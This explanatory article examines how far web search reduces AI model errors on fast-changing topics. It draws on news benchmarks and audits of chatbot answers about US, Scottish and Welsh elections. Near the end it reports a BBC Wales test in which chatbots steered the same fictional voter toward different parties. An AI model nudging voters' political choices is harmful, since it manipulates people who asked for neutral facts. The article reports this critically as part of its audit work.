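# Web search as a partial fix for AI errors on local, fast-changing topics such as regional elections

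## How an assistant uses web search to answer a question

Search grounding means having a language model search for documents and base its answer on them. In assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the documents are mostly pages from the live web. Without search, the model can rely only on its training data, which is out of date and contains little about local matters. Search prevents many of the resulting errors, but it adds several steps, and each can introduce new errors. Regional and local elections are a hard case because the facts are recent and obscure.

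### What a model can answer from training alone

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Parametric memory is what the model can state from its parameters alone. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which events are missing from the training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating that date, explains that retraining a large model is often impractical and can damage its existing abilities, so developers rarely make major updates between releases and the cutoff seldom moves. Outsiders often cannot tell exactly where the cutoff lies. The release date sets an upper limit for models with downloadable parameters, but it is a less reliable guide for models that companies offer only through their own interfaces.

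When a fact changes after a model's training cutoff, the model tends to give the old answer with full confidence. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models who held posts such as head of government or sports coach in a given year. One of the models, Llama 2, has a cutoff of September 2022. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff, instead of Shapiro. The study separates such outdated answers from confabulations, in which the name matches no recorded holder of the post.

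The models' confidence did not indicate which facts had changed. Existing methods that look for signs of uncertainty or error scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that Elbadry and colleagues trained on the models' internal activity scored between 0.80 and 0.93, so that activity contains some information about which facts are out of date, even though the models' answers don't show it. All six models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the result may not apply to the much larger models behind current assistants.

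Models struggle with rare facts even when those facts never change. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that a model's ability to answer a factual question depends on how many training documents mention the people or things involved. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reported a similar link between accuracy and a subject's popularity, and found that looking things up helped greatly with obscure subjects but could mislead models about well-known ones.

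Some facts, such as who filed to run for a county council, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a lower bound on errors for such facts that depends on the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data.

Newer models have stored far more facts, but they cannot always recall them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they had it complete the text leading up to that fact. They then tested recall with ordinary questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting it reason before answering added about 20 points on the rare facts. The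 researchers chose only facts that do not change over time, whereas lists of council candidates usually do change and are not in an encyclopedia.

### Why regional elections are hard

Election rules in the United States differ across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT and Google's AI search handle voters' questions, notes that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places can depend on the state, county or even precinct, and change with every election cycle. Candidate lists change even faster, with each filing, withdrawal and deadline. Arizona's race for governor had at least nine declared candidates in early 2026, and filing was still open.

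Few web pages report local, fast-changing facts. The office that runs an election publishes a change first, and other sites may copy it late or never. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tests AI systems on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Many of the questions depend on small local news outlets, county newsletters or municipal reports, which vary in format and are rarely fully indexed by search engines. The best system in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, answered 56.8% of the non-numerical questions correctly.

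Old pages also stay online. A candidate list from four years ago has the right office and district, and often some of the right names, so it can look like a good match for a question about this year.

### The open web and closed collections

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching documents and adding them to a model's input before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they connected a language model to a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. To show that they could update the system without retraining it, they asked it about 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It got 70% and 68% right when the index matched the year in question, and 12% and 4% when it did not.

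That index was a closed collection. Some institutions still search a curated corpus, a set of documents they have vetted, instead of the open web. This keeps out junk pages, but someone has to add each new fact. Open web search covers far more and picks up changes sooner, but it also brings in unvetted pages. Some arrangements fall in between. For example, developers who use Anthropic's *Web search tool* can limit results to a list of domains, such as those of election offices.

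### From question to cited answer

Suppose a voter in District 4 of the fictional Alder County asks an assistant, a week after filing closes, "Who is standing in my district?" The candidates on the county clerk's list are Brandt, Hale, Okafor and Ruiz. A newspaper article from January lists Brandt, Hale and Dunn, but Dunn has since withdrawn. A page with the results of the 2022 race between Hale and Moss is also still online.

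The assistant first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge. Google describes a similar check for Gemini. Google charges developers $14 per 1,000 queries the model runs after a free monthly allowance, so they have a reason to limit searches. In one of OpenAI's developer interfaces the model always searches, while in another it can choose. The voter's question contains no date or word like "current", and *LLMLagBench* warns that models may miss questions that are only implicitly time-sensitive. If the assistant doesn't search, it may answer with Hale and Moss, or make up names.

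Next the model writes a query. It has to turn "my district" into something like "Alder County Council District 4 candidates 2026". Anthropic's tool accepts an approximate location for the user, but nothing more precise than a city, which can contain many districts. The model may also pick the wrong kind of district, such as a congressional one, or leave out the year. The search then returns accurate pages about another race. Microsoft offers a fast mode that forwards the user's query without rewriting it.

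The search engine then fetches pages that might match. If the clerk posted the list as a scanned file that the engine never indexed, the results will not include it, and ranking or careful reading cannot fix that. This is a retrieval failure, in which no search result contains the needed fact.

For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. The chatbots, tested in February 2026, were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause and attributed 38.8% to retrieval failure, with many cases involving very local details and specific names. The three models agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of the errors, so this share is rough. Retrieval failure could plausibly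 be more common for the website of a small election office, because search engines index the BBC well.

Ranking orders the fetched pages by estimated relevance, and the model reads only the top few. If the January article ranks above the clerk's list, the assistant may answer "Brandt, Hale and Dunn". This is source divergence, in which the model answers from a search result that is on the right topic but reports a different specific fact. It caused 32.7% of the errors in the BBC test. These mistakes are hard to notice because the assistant hasn't invented anything.

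Errors are less common once the model is reading the right page. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 3.3% of errors to misreading a correct source, 4.5% to attaching a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, and 1.8% to confusing dates. In Alder County, the clerk's file might hold every district in one long table, and the model could copy the row for District 14. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters the results before they reach the model. This reduces the amount of text the model reads, but too narrow a filter could drop the relevant row. Each result also includes the date the site was last updated, which may be much later than the date of the list on it.

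The model writes its answer using both the pages it has read and its training. In 8.2% of the errors in the BBC test, the model's own reasoning or training overrode the retrieved evidence. For example, our voter's assistant might add Moss to the list of candidates because Moss ran last time. Another 1.5% of the errors came from dropping or misapplying a qualifier, such as changing "has announced a campaign" to "is on the ballot".

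Models differ in how well they use search results. Among two 2025 models tested on the non-numerical questions in *LocalBench*, search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5% to 56.8% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's score fell because it integrated the search results poorly.

Finally, the system attaches citations. Google's tool records where a passage of the answer starts and ends and links it to a web address. A citation can still be unsupported, meaning that the linked page does not contain the claim. A system that cites more often is also not necessarily more accurate. In the BBC test, GPT-5 cited at least one web address in 97.8% of its responses and answered 85.0% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro cited at least one in 84.7% of its responses and answered 93.7% correctly.

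Many assistants can repeat these steps. In what Microsoft calls agentic search, the model looks at the results and decides whether to keep searching, which takes longer. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches. A second search might find the clerk's list after the first has missed it, but only if something in the first results prompts the model to look again. The January article might not prompt another search, because the three names it gives are plausible.

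### True, complete and supported answers

An answer is true if every statement in it is correct, complete if it includes everything the user asked for, and supported if each cited page backs the statement it is cited for. Three possible answers to the Alder County voter's question show that an answer can have any one of these properties without the other two.

| People named as standing | Page cited | True | Complete | Supported |
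|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt, Ruiz | 2022 results | Yes | No | No |
| Brandt, Hale, Okafor, Ruiz, Dunn | Clerk's list | No | Yes | No |
| Brandt, Hale, Dunn | January article | No | No | Yes |

Brandt and Ruiz are both running, but two other candidates are missing, and the 2022 page mentions neither of those two. The list of five includes all four candidates on the ballot, plus Dunn, who withdrew and is not on the clerk's list. The error in the newspaper answer is probably the hardest for the voter to catch, because clicking the link seems to confirm the answer.

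Studies that check only accuracy or only completeness can give a misleading picture. States United assessed the two separately when it tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search in January and February 2026. It found no verifiable factual errors in 402 responses, though some of Google's were just lists of links, with no claims to check. But 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out declared candidates.

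## How much web search reduces errors on recent news

As part of a February 2026 test on same-day BBC news, Suzgun and colleagues asked AI assistants the same questions with and without web search. Search removed about 93% of Grok 4's errors on English questions, but only about 38% of GPT-5's errors on Hindi questions. The questions were multiple choice, precisely worded and about well-covered stories, so search would probably help less with a voter's question about a county council race.

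### A two-week test on BBC news

From 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected the top fifteen articles each day from six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service, so the articles are not translations of a single English feed. Gemini 3 Flash turned each day's articles from each service into 25 questions in that service's language. The six assistants each answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers in total.

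Each question had five options and asked about a detail such as a figure, a name, a place or a quotation. One asked for the host city of the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. The wrong options were often close to the right answer, such as a similar number or a different speaker. The assistants used their own companies' search tools and answered each day's questions at the same time, so none could benefit from pages that appeared later.

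| Model | All six services | US & Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% |

Average accuracy across all models and services was 88.1%. Gemini 3 Flash made about one error in every 22 questions, and GPT-5 about one in every 7. GPT-4o mini is an older, smaller model that the researchers included for reference. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions, and its lead over Grok 4 is too small to mean much. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services and 79.3% for Hindi.

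### The same questions without search

The researchers also ran four of the models on the US & Canada questions with search switched off. Accuracy was 51–61% without search and 89–97% with it. The drop ranged from 31 percentage points for GPT-5 to 46 for Grok 4.

Models whose training data ended at least a year before the events can score above 50%, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is possible because same-day news often concerns people and disputes that were already in the training data, so a model can rule out some of the options without knowing what happened that day.

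Without search, models do much worse when they have no options to choose from. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI short, headline-style descriptions of 2,267 Canadian news stories and asked what they knew. For stories after the training cutoff, the companies' cheaper models were accurate 11% of the time and their flagship models 7% of the time. Even these figures may be too high, because some models invented events or gave accounts too vague to be wrong. The stories all came from national outlets, so models would probably have done worse on local news. Much of the 51–61% in the BBC test therefore probably came from help in the options and the wording of the questions.

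### The share of errors removed

A gain in percentage points can be misleading, because it depends on how many errors there were to begin with. A gain of 20 points removes 40% of the errors if the model started at 50%, but 80% if it started at 75%. The share of errors removed takes the starting point into account:

share of errors removed = (accuracy with search − accuracy without search) / (1 − accuracy without search)

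Grok 4 answered 25 US and Canada questions a day. It averaged 12.2 errors a day without search and 0.8 with it, so search reduced errors by about 93%.

GPT-5 scored 88.6% on the same questions with search and about 58% without it. Search therefore removed about 73% of its errors.

The researchers repeated the comparison for all six services and found the smallest gains in Hindi. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy there by only about 15 points, from roughly 60.4% to 75.4%, which removed about 38% of its errors (15.0 / 39.6). Without search, GPT-5 did about as well in Hindi as in English, so the gap between the two languages comes almost entirely from how much search helped. In Hindi, the assistants often relied on English pages that gave different details.

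The formula measures a net change, because search can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If search causes more errors than it fixes, the share is negative.

### Why everyday questions are harder

People rarely give an assistant five options to choose from. To see how much the options helped, Suzgun and colleagues gave the models the questions from one day, 6 April 2026, both with and without options, which produced 850 pairs of answers. Three language models graded the open answers, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2–71.1% without, depending on the grader. The graders accepted paraphrases and close rounding but marked answers such as "I could not find" as wrong. Some of the drop may come from models declining to answer, which harms a voter less than a false answer does.

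The project page *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries* reports that Grok 4 fell from 92.7% with answer options to about 79% without them, and GPT-5 from 81.3% to about 65%. It also reports that the models' ranking stayed the same, but in its own figures Claude 4.5 Sonnet dropped from second to fourth.

This check did not include a run without search, so the share of errors that search removed on open questions is unknown, but it has an upper limit. The formula for that share can be written as 1 minus the ratio of the error rate with search to the error rate without it. Since the error rate without search cannot be more than 100%, the share cannot be higher than the accuracy with search. Search therefore removed at most about 79% of Grok 4's errors and about 66% of GPT-5's on that day's open questions. These limits cover all six languages, so they are not directly comparable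 with the English figures of 93% and 73%.

Multiple-choice options helped GPT-5 answer one question correctly despite an arithmetic mistake. The question was about the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, which was about 6,240 per 100,000 people. GPT-5 divided a count of licences by the province's population in 2019, miscalculated the result as about 6,050, and picked the right option because it was the closest. If the question had been open-ended, 6,050 could have counted as an error.

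Multiple choice raised scores overall, but the options can also cause errors. GPT-5 correctly explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, but then chose the letter for the Ministry of External Affairs. About 9% of errors in the main test came from models that had found the right information but gave malformed answers.

The choice of news source also helped the assistants, because BBC stories are easy to find and many other outlets cover them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so it must have found most of the facts elsewhere or worked them out from the options. Those approaches are less likely to work for a list of council candidates.

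The questions were also more precise than most people's. Unlike the Alder County voter's question, each one gave the date and usually named the event, the people and the exact detail to find. Real questions can also contain mistakes, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added a false detail to some of theirs.

The study did not compare the assistants with people, because the researchers found it too difficult to do so in real time. So it doesn't show whether a person using an ordinary search engine would have done better or worse.

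### Earlier tests and why they age

RealTimeQA, which Kasai and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early test on current events. It takes new questions every week from news quizzes such as CNN's. The best systems with search scored roughly 60% at first and in the low 80s by 2024. The top scores of about 95% in the BBC test suggest that assistants have improved a great deal since, but the two tests use different questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

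In FreshQA, Vu and colleagues keep 600 questions fixed and update the answers as the world changes. Newer models learn many of these answers in training, so the test is a poor measure of how well they search. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, without internet access, correctly answered 74.3% of FreshQA overall and 46.8% of its fast-changing questions.

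*LiveNewsBench* tests models on questions written from recent news, which Zhang and colleagues plan to replace every quarter. The main results come from 200 questions about events in November and December 2025, all checked by a person. The questions require short open answers and combine information from several articles. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.5%. Some correct answers were informed guesses. For example, several models correctly guessed that the CIA was behind a strike on a Venezuelan dock, based on its long history of covert operations abroad.

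### Results for newer models

Search helped every model that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without it, but by very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 13.0% to 82.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 21.5% to 74.0%. In this comparison, the models used a search tool that the researchers built, with a limit of five searches and five page visits per question.

GPT-5.2's score rose to 90.0% when it used OpenAI's own search tool, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell to 40.0% with Anthropic's. The researchers could not see enough of how these tools worked to explain the difference. Each score is for a model paired with a particular search tool, and may not hold for the same model in another product.

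*You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), a vendor's test by the software company Braintrust, evaluated newer models in August 2026 on 1,329 *LiveNewsBench* questions about events from May to December 2025. With their companies' own search tools, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 50.7% to 81.2% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 24.7% to 78.8%.

Search helped more with newer events. On events from May 2025, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 63.9% without search and 78.7% with OpenAI's tool, so search removed 41% of its errors. On events from December, it scored 34.2% without search and 79.8% with it, a 69% reduction in errors. Accuracy with search was almost the same for both months, but the model could answer far more of the May questions from training alone. For questions about a candidate who filed last week, almost every correct answer has to come from search.

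In Braintrust's test, a tool from the search company You.com raised four models' average accuracy on politics and elections from 20.6% to 75.4%. Of the ten topics, only disasters and accidents scored lower, while sports reached 88.1%. One question asked how many seats nationwide went to the party that won the most seats in Nineveh province in Iraq's 2025 parliamentary election. The answer was 26, but GPT-5.6 Terra answered 30 when it used OpenAI's tool.

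Assistants do better when a question asks for a single fact. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for or who runs a company. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of open questions about them correctly without search and 93.5% with OpenAI's search. The researchers also gave several models a fixed list of ten search results that always included a page with the current fact. Even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then scored 85.8%. Both scores with search results exclude questions the model declined to answer.

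Search removes a smaller share of errors when the questions are hard and the available pages disagree. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks. The questions came from three earlier collections, including FreshQA. Search raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, the best model overall, only from 48.6% to 70.1%. It reached 85.7% on the FreshQA questions but 54.7% on those from SealQA, a collection whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed. Hu and colleagues found that the two best models often had the information they needed but followed a conflicting page.

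The table applies the same formula to all of these tests.

| Test | Date | Model | Without search | With search | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, English | Tested February 2026 | Grok 4 | 51.2% | 96.8% | 93% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, English | Tested February 2026 | GPT-5 | about 58% | 88.6% | 73% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, Hindi | Tested February 2026 | GPT-5 | about 60% | 75.4% | 38% |
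| Zhang and colleagues | Published February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Published February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 67% |
| Braintrust | Tested August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 78.8% | 72% |
| Braintrust | Tested August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 81.2% | 62% |
| Walters and colleagues | Tested August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3% | 93.5% | 92% |
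| Hu and colleagues | Published October 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 46% |
| Hu and colleagues | Published October 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 42% |
| Hu and colleagues | Published October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 31% |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tests used different questions and search tools. The 92% for GPT-5.6 Luna is also somewhat inflated, since the model's score with search excludes the questions it declined to answer.

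None of these tests concentrates on local topics. *LocalBench*, the 2025 test on US counties, does, and search helped much less on it. On its non-numerical questions, search removed only about 9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and increased GPT-4.1's errors by about 22%. Both models are older than most of those in the table, so newer models may do better.

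## What tests on state and regional elections found

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the share of answers to voters' questions that contained an error ranged from 0% to more than 40%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the testers asked and what they counted as an error. AI assistants did fairly well on statewide rules, such as how to register. They often left candidates off lists, and about a fifth of the congressional districts they named for addresses were wrong.

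### An early test in January 2024

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) describes a test by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study. More than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models: Claude, Gemini, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. The testers used developer interfaces, and the models appear to have answered without web search.

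Teams of experts rated each of the 130 answers and, by majority vote, judged 51% inaccurate and 38% incomplete. Some errors concerned rules that had been in force for years. Nevada began same-day voter registration in 2019, but answers from four of the five models gave a registration deadline weeks before election day. None of the five models correctly answered that Texas bans campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at polling places.

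Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the public does not use Llama 2's developer interface. Meta said that when it put the same questions to Meta AI, its consumer product, most answers directed voters to their state's election authorities. Some testers still used developer interfaces in 2026, so the same objection applies to their results.

### Rules that apply to a whole state

States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search in two rounds. In September and October 2025, it asked how to register and when the primary and general elections would take place in six states. Its researchers checked the 497 answers against official state election sites and found at least one wrong claim in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, they asked a wider set of questions about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and found no errors in 402 answers.

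The assistants probably improved, but it is unclear by how much, because the two rounds used different questions and different sets of states. Google also lowered the second round's error count when it began replacing its written summaries on election questions with bare lists of links, around 2 February 2026. All 79 of its answers to an account with a history of reading election-sceptic sites were lists of links, as were many of its answers in private browsing.

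De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) used a stricter scoring rule in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a test of six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation. In mid-June 2026, they asked each model 20 prompts about each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the prompts were ordinary voters' questions about topics such as postal voting and identification, and the other five contained false or misleading claims.

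Before scoring the ordinary questions, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each one, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes to the law. They marked an answer incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. A language model flagged possible problems, and then seven analysts scored the answers by hand.

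Of the 900 English answers to ordinary questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete and 12% were outdated or wrong. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete. The models differed widely in English:

| Model | Accurate and complete answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% |
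| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% |

The researchers asked each question only once per model and language, and a model can answer the same question differently on another try. The gap between the top two models and the rest is too large for this variation to explain, but the order of the bottom four is unreliable. The researchers collected Muse Spark's answers by hand from Meta's chatbot but used developer interfaces for the other five models.

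De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past disputes about elections, so error rates may be lower in a typical state. Results varied among the ten states. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of its answers fully right, and the best and worst models were 23 points apart. Scores ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. These figures appear to combine both languages. The researchers think that Arizona's current rules are hard to find online, which limits every model's score, and that the wider ranges in Ohio and North Carolina reflect differences in the models' abilities.

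The models did better when asked about a specific rule. In Utah, voters must write four identifying digits on a postal ballot, but if they forget, officials can check the signature instead. Ten of the 12 answers to a direct question about the digits mentioned the signature check. A voter who has never heard of the rule can only ask a broader question. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained what happens without them.

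The researchers had web search switched on, but the models did not always use it. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models had probably not searched when they gave answers with no citations, and only about a third of those answers were complete. This fits the large gains from search in tests on recent news, but it is not a controlled comparison, because the questions the models answered from memory may have differed from the others.

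The models did much better on prompts that contained false or misleading claims. They rejected the claim in 91% of the English answers and endorsed it in only 4 of 300. They did best on well-known claims about fraud in past elections, probably because journalists and fact-checkers have written a lot about them. A new rumour about one county's ballot boxes wouldn't have that coverage, so the 91% rate may not apply to it.

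Some of the wrong answers to ordinary questions could have had serious consequences. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November. Several answers suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states. The same model sometimes got a rule right in one answer and wrong in another.

The developer interfaces may also have affected the results, because they can lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards that companies build into their consumer products. Each prompt started a new conversation, whereas a real voter can add details or ask a follow-up question. OpenAI and Anthropic partner with Democracy Works, a non-profit that provides voting information. De la Fuente and colleagues note that the June results may not fully reflect any improvement from these partnerships.

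### Lists of candidates

In its second round, States United also asked who was running for three statewide offices. It marked a list incomplete if any known declared candidate was missing, so a list missing one name counted the same as one missing six. For Google, it applied this scoring only to the written summaries.

| Office | ChatGPT's incomplete lists | Google's incomplete lists |
|---|---|---|
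| Governor | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% |

These percentages come from very few answers. The figures by office and by state are consistent with ChatGPT having given 18 answers about candidates for governor, 16 of them incomplete, and Google having given nine, four of them incomplete. A repeat of the test could easily produce a different gap between the two assistants.

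Arizona accounts for many of the incomplete candidate lists. For governor, all of the Arizona lists were incomplete, compared with 77.8% for Michigan and 44.4% for Pennsylvania. For attorney general, 77.8% of the Arizona lists and 11.1% of the Michigan lists were incomplete. Arizona's fields in both races were large and still changing.

States United calls this a structural limit of assistants, because they retrieve pages only periodically while the candidates keep changing. But an assistant that searches when the voter asks can find that day's list of filings if the search engine has indexed it. The choice of sources may matter just as much. ChatGPT's answers about candidates for governor averaged 5.6 links to Wikipedia, and almost none of either assistant's answers about candidates linked directly to a state election site.

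Voters therefore got incomplete lists and no direct link to the office that could complete them. Across all questions, 39.4% of ChatGPT's answers mentioned the state's election site, as did 55.6% of Google's written summaries and none of its lists of links. Those link lists included some state government pages but did not mark which link was the official one.

Tests in Scotland and Wales asked about smaller areas. The British think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and Replika for *Electoral Hallucinations*, its report on the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026. According to Robinson (2026), in *A Scottish Post*, it asked each service 75 questions about three constituencies on 27 March. Factual errors appeared in 34.1% of the answers, and 8.75% of all answers were entirely wrong. Fully accurate answers made up 55.6%, and the remaining tenth or so may have been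 refusals or empty responses.

One answer named a candidate who did not exist. Others gave the wrong election date, wrongly stated that voters needed identification, or described a made-up expenses scandal. A false claim of scandal could harm a real person as well as mislead voters. The 34.1% figure also covers questions about voting rules and candidates' records, so it is not an error rate for candidate lists alone.

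The rate also depends on which services Demos included. Replika, a companion app designed for conversation, made errors in 56.4% of its answers, compared with 46.2% for ChatGPT, 21.8% for Gemini and 9.0% for Grok. These percentages fit 78 answers per service better than 75, so the published counts may be slightly off. Without Replika, the overall rate would be about 28–29%, if each service gave roughly the same number of answers.

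It is also unclear how many of these answers used web search. Google AI Overviews writes its summaries from search results, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok can answer with or without searching. The 34.1% therefore probably covers both answers based on web pages and answers based on training alone, and the differences between the services may partly reflect how often each one searched.

Shortly before the Welsh Senedd election, also in May 2026, BBC Wales tested six chatbots with fictional voter profiles. According to Robinson, chatbots placed voters in the wrong constituency, named candidates who were not standing and left out some who were. Gemini suggested a Senedd member who had died in 2025. The test also found that different chatbots steered the same fictional voter towards different parties. It did not produce an overall error rate.

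### Questions about a single address

To tell voters who will be on their own ballot, an assistant has to match their address to a district, even if it has a complete list of the state's candidates. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, tested this for *The Washington Post* before the November midterms. They asked six chatbots to list every race and candidate for addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. The United States has a little over 3,100 counties, so each address probably went to only one chatbot.

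In 48% of the guides, the chatbot did not say which congressional district the address was in. It named the right district in about 41% and a wrong one in about 11%, so when it did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time.

The chatbots differed in how often they named a House district. Claude and Alexa+ named a wrong district for more than one in five addresses. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually named no district. Leaving out the district is better than naming a wrong one, since the voter at least knows that something is missing. But an answer without it is still a poor voter guide, because every voter had a House race on the ballot.

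Getting a voter's district wrong can make the rest of a guide useless. Google AI Mode placed an address from Maryland's 4th district in the 5th and said that Steny Hoyer was running there, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. Some guides also got statewide races wrong. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year. Claude listed two Wyoming politicians as opponents for the US Senate, but one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction. OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with Democracy Works did not prevent such errors. Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to voter-guide websites, many of which appeared to be machine-written.

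Using addresses from every county gives thinly populated rural counties the same weight as Los Angeles County. Rural counties get less news coverage, but most lie entirely within one congressional district, so an assistant often needs only the county's name to find the district. Cities get more coverage, but many contain several districts. The error rate for a typical American voter could therefore be higher or lower than 22%.

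The companies responded quickly. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused its voter guides. OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT handled such requests after the *Post* contacted it. The results may no longer reflect how either product behaves.

### Whether accuracy falls as questions become more local

The results suggest that assistants are less accurate on candidate lists than on statewide rules, and less accurate still on questions about single addresses. The first difference has better evidence because States United asked the same assistants about rules and candidates in the same weeks. It found more incomplete answers about candidates than about any other topic.

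But how local the topic is cannot explain that result, because a race for governor is statewide, just as registration rules are. The lists for Arizona were also worse than those for Pennsylvania, even though they covered the same office. The number of candidates and how often the field changes seem to matter more than the size of the place. If so, a county race with two candidates who filed months ago could be easier to get right than a crowded race for governor, as long as a web page lists them.

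The evidence is weaker for addresses. The *Post*'s 22% error rate covers only congressional districts, and its report gives no comparable rate for statewide facts in the same guides. The ballots were final by late October, and Jevin West, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told the *Post* that where people vote and who is running do not change that fast. The address errors therefore need a different explanation from the incomplete lists that States United found while candidates were still filing. An assistant needs a map or lookup tool to place an address in a district, and a page of search results often contains neither.

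Questions that depend on a voter's address can also get some of the safest answers. When States United asked for the closest polling place in a state, without giving an address, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 88.2% of its answers, compared with 33.6% for other questions. Google's written summaries always mentioned it. In the 2024 test that Proof News reported, experts asked where to vote in seven zip codes. Gemini was inaccurate in six of the seven cases and often gave long lists of wrong addresses, while GPT-4 consistently linked to official sources instead of naming polling places.

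Local questions therefore seem to cause the most harm when an assistant tries to answer them itself. None of these tests made a proper comparison, which would ask the same assistants about rules, candidate lists and full addresses in the same week, score all the answers the same way, and count referrals to an official lookup tool separately.

### Why error rates range from 0% to over 40%

ChatGPT's error rates alone span almost the whole range. States United found no errors in its answers in January and February 2026, while Demos found errors in 46.2% of its answers in late March. A model is unlikely to get that much worse in a few weeks, so the gap is probably due mainly to the questions. States United asked mostly about voting procedures and the names of candidates for major offices, while Demos asked about individual constituencies and the candidates in them.

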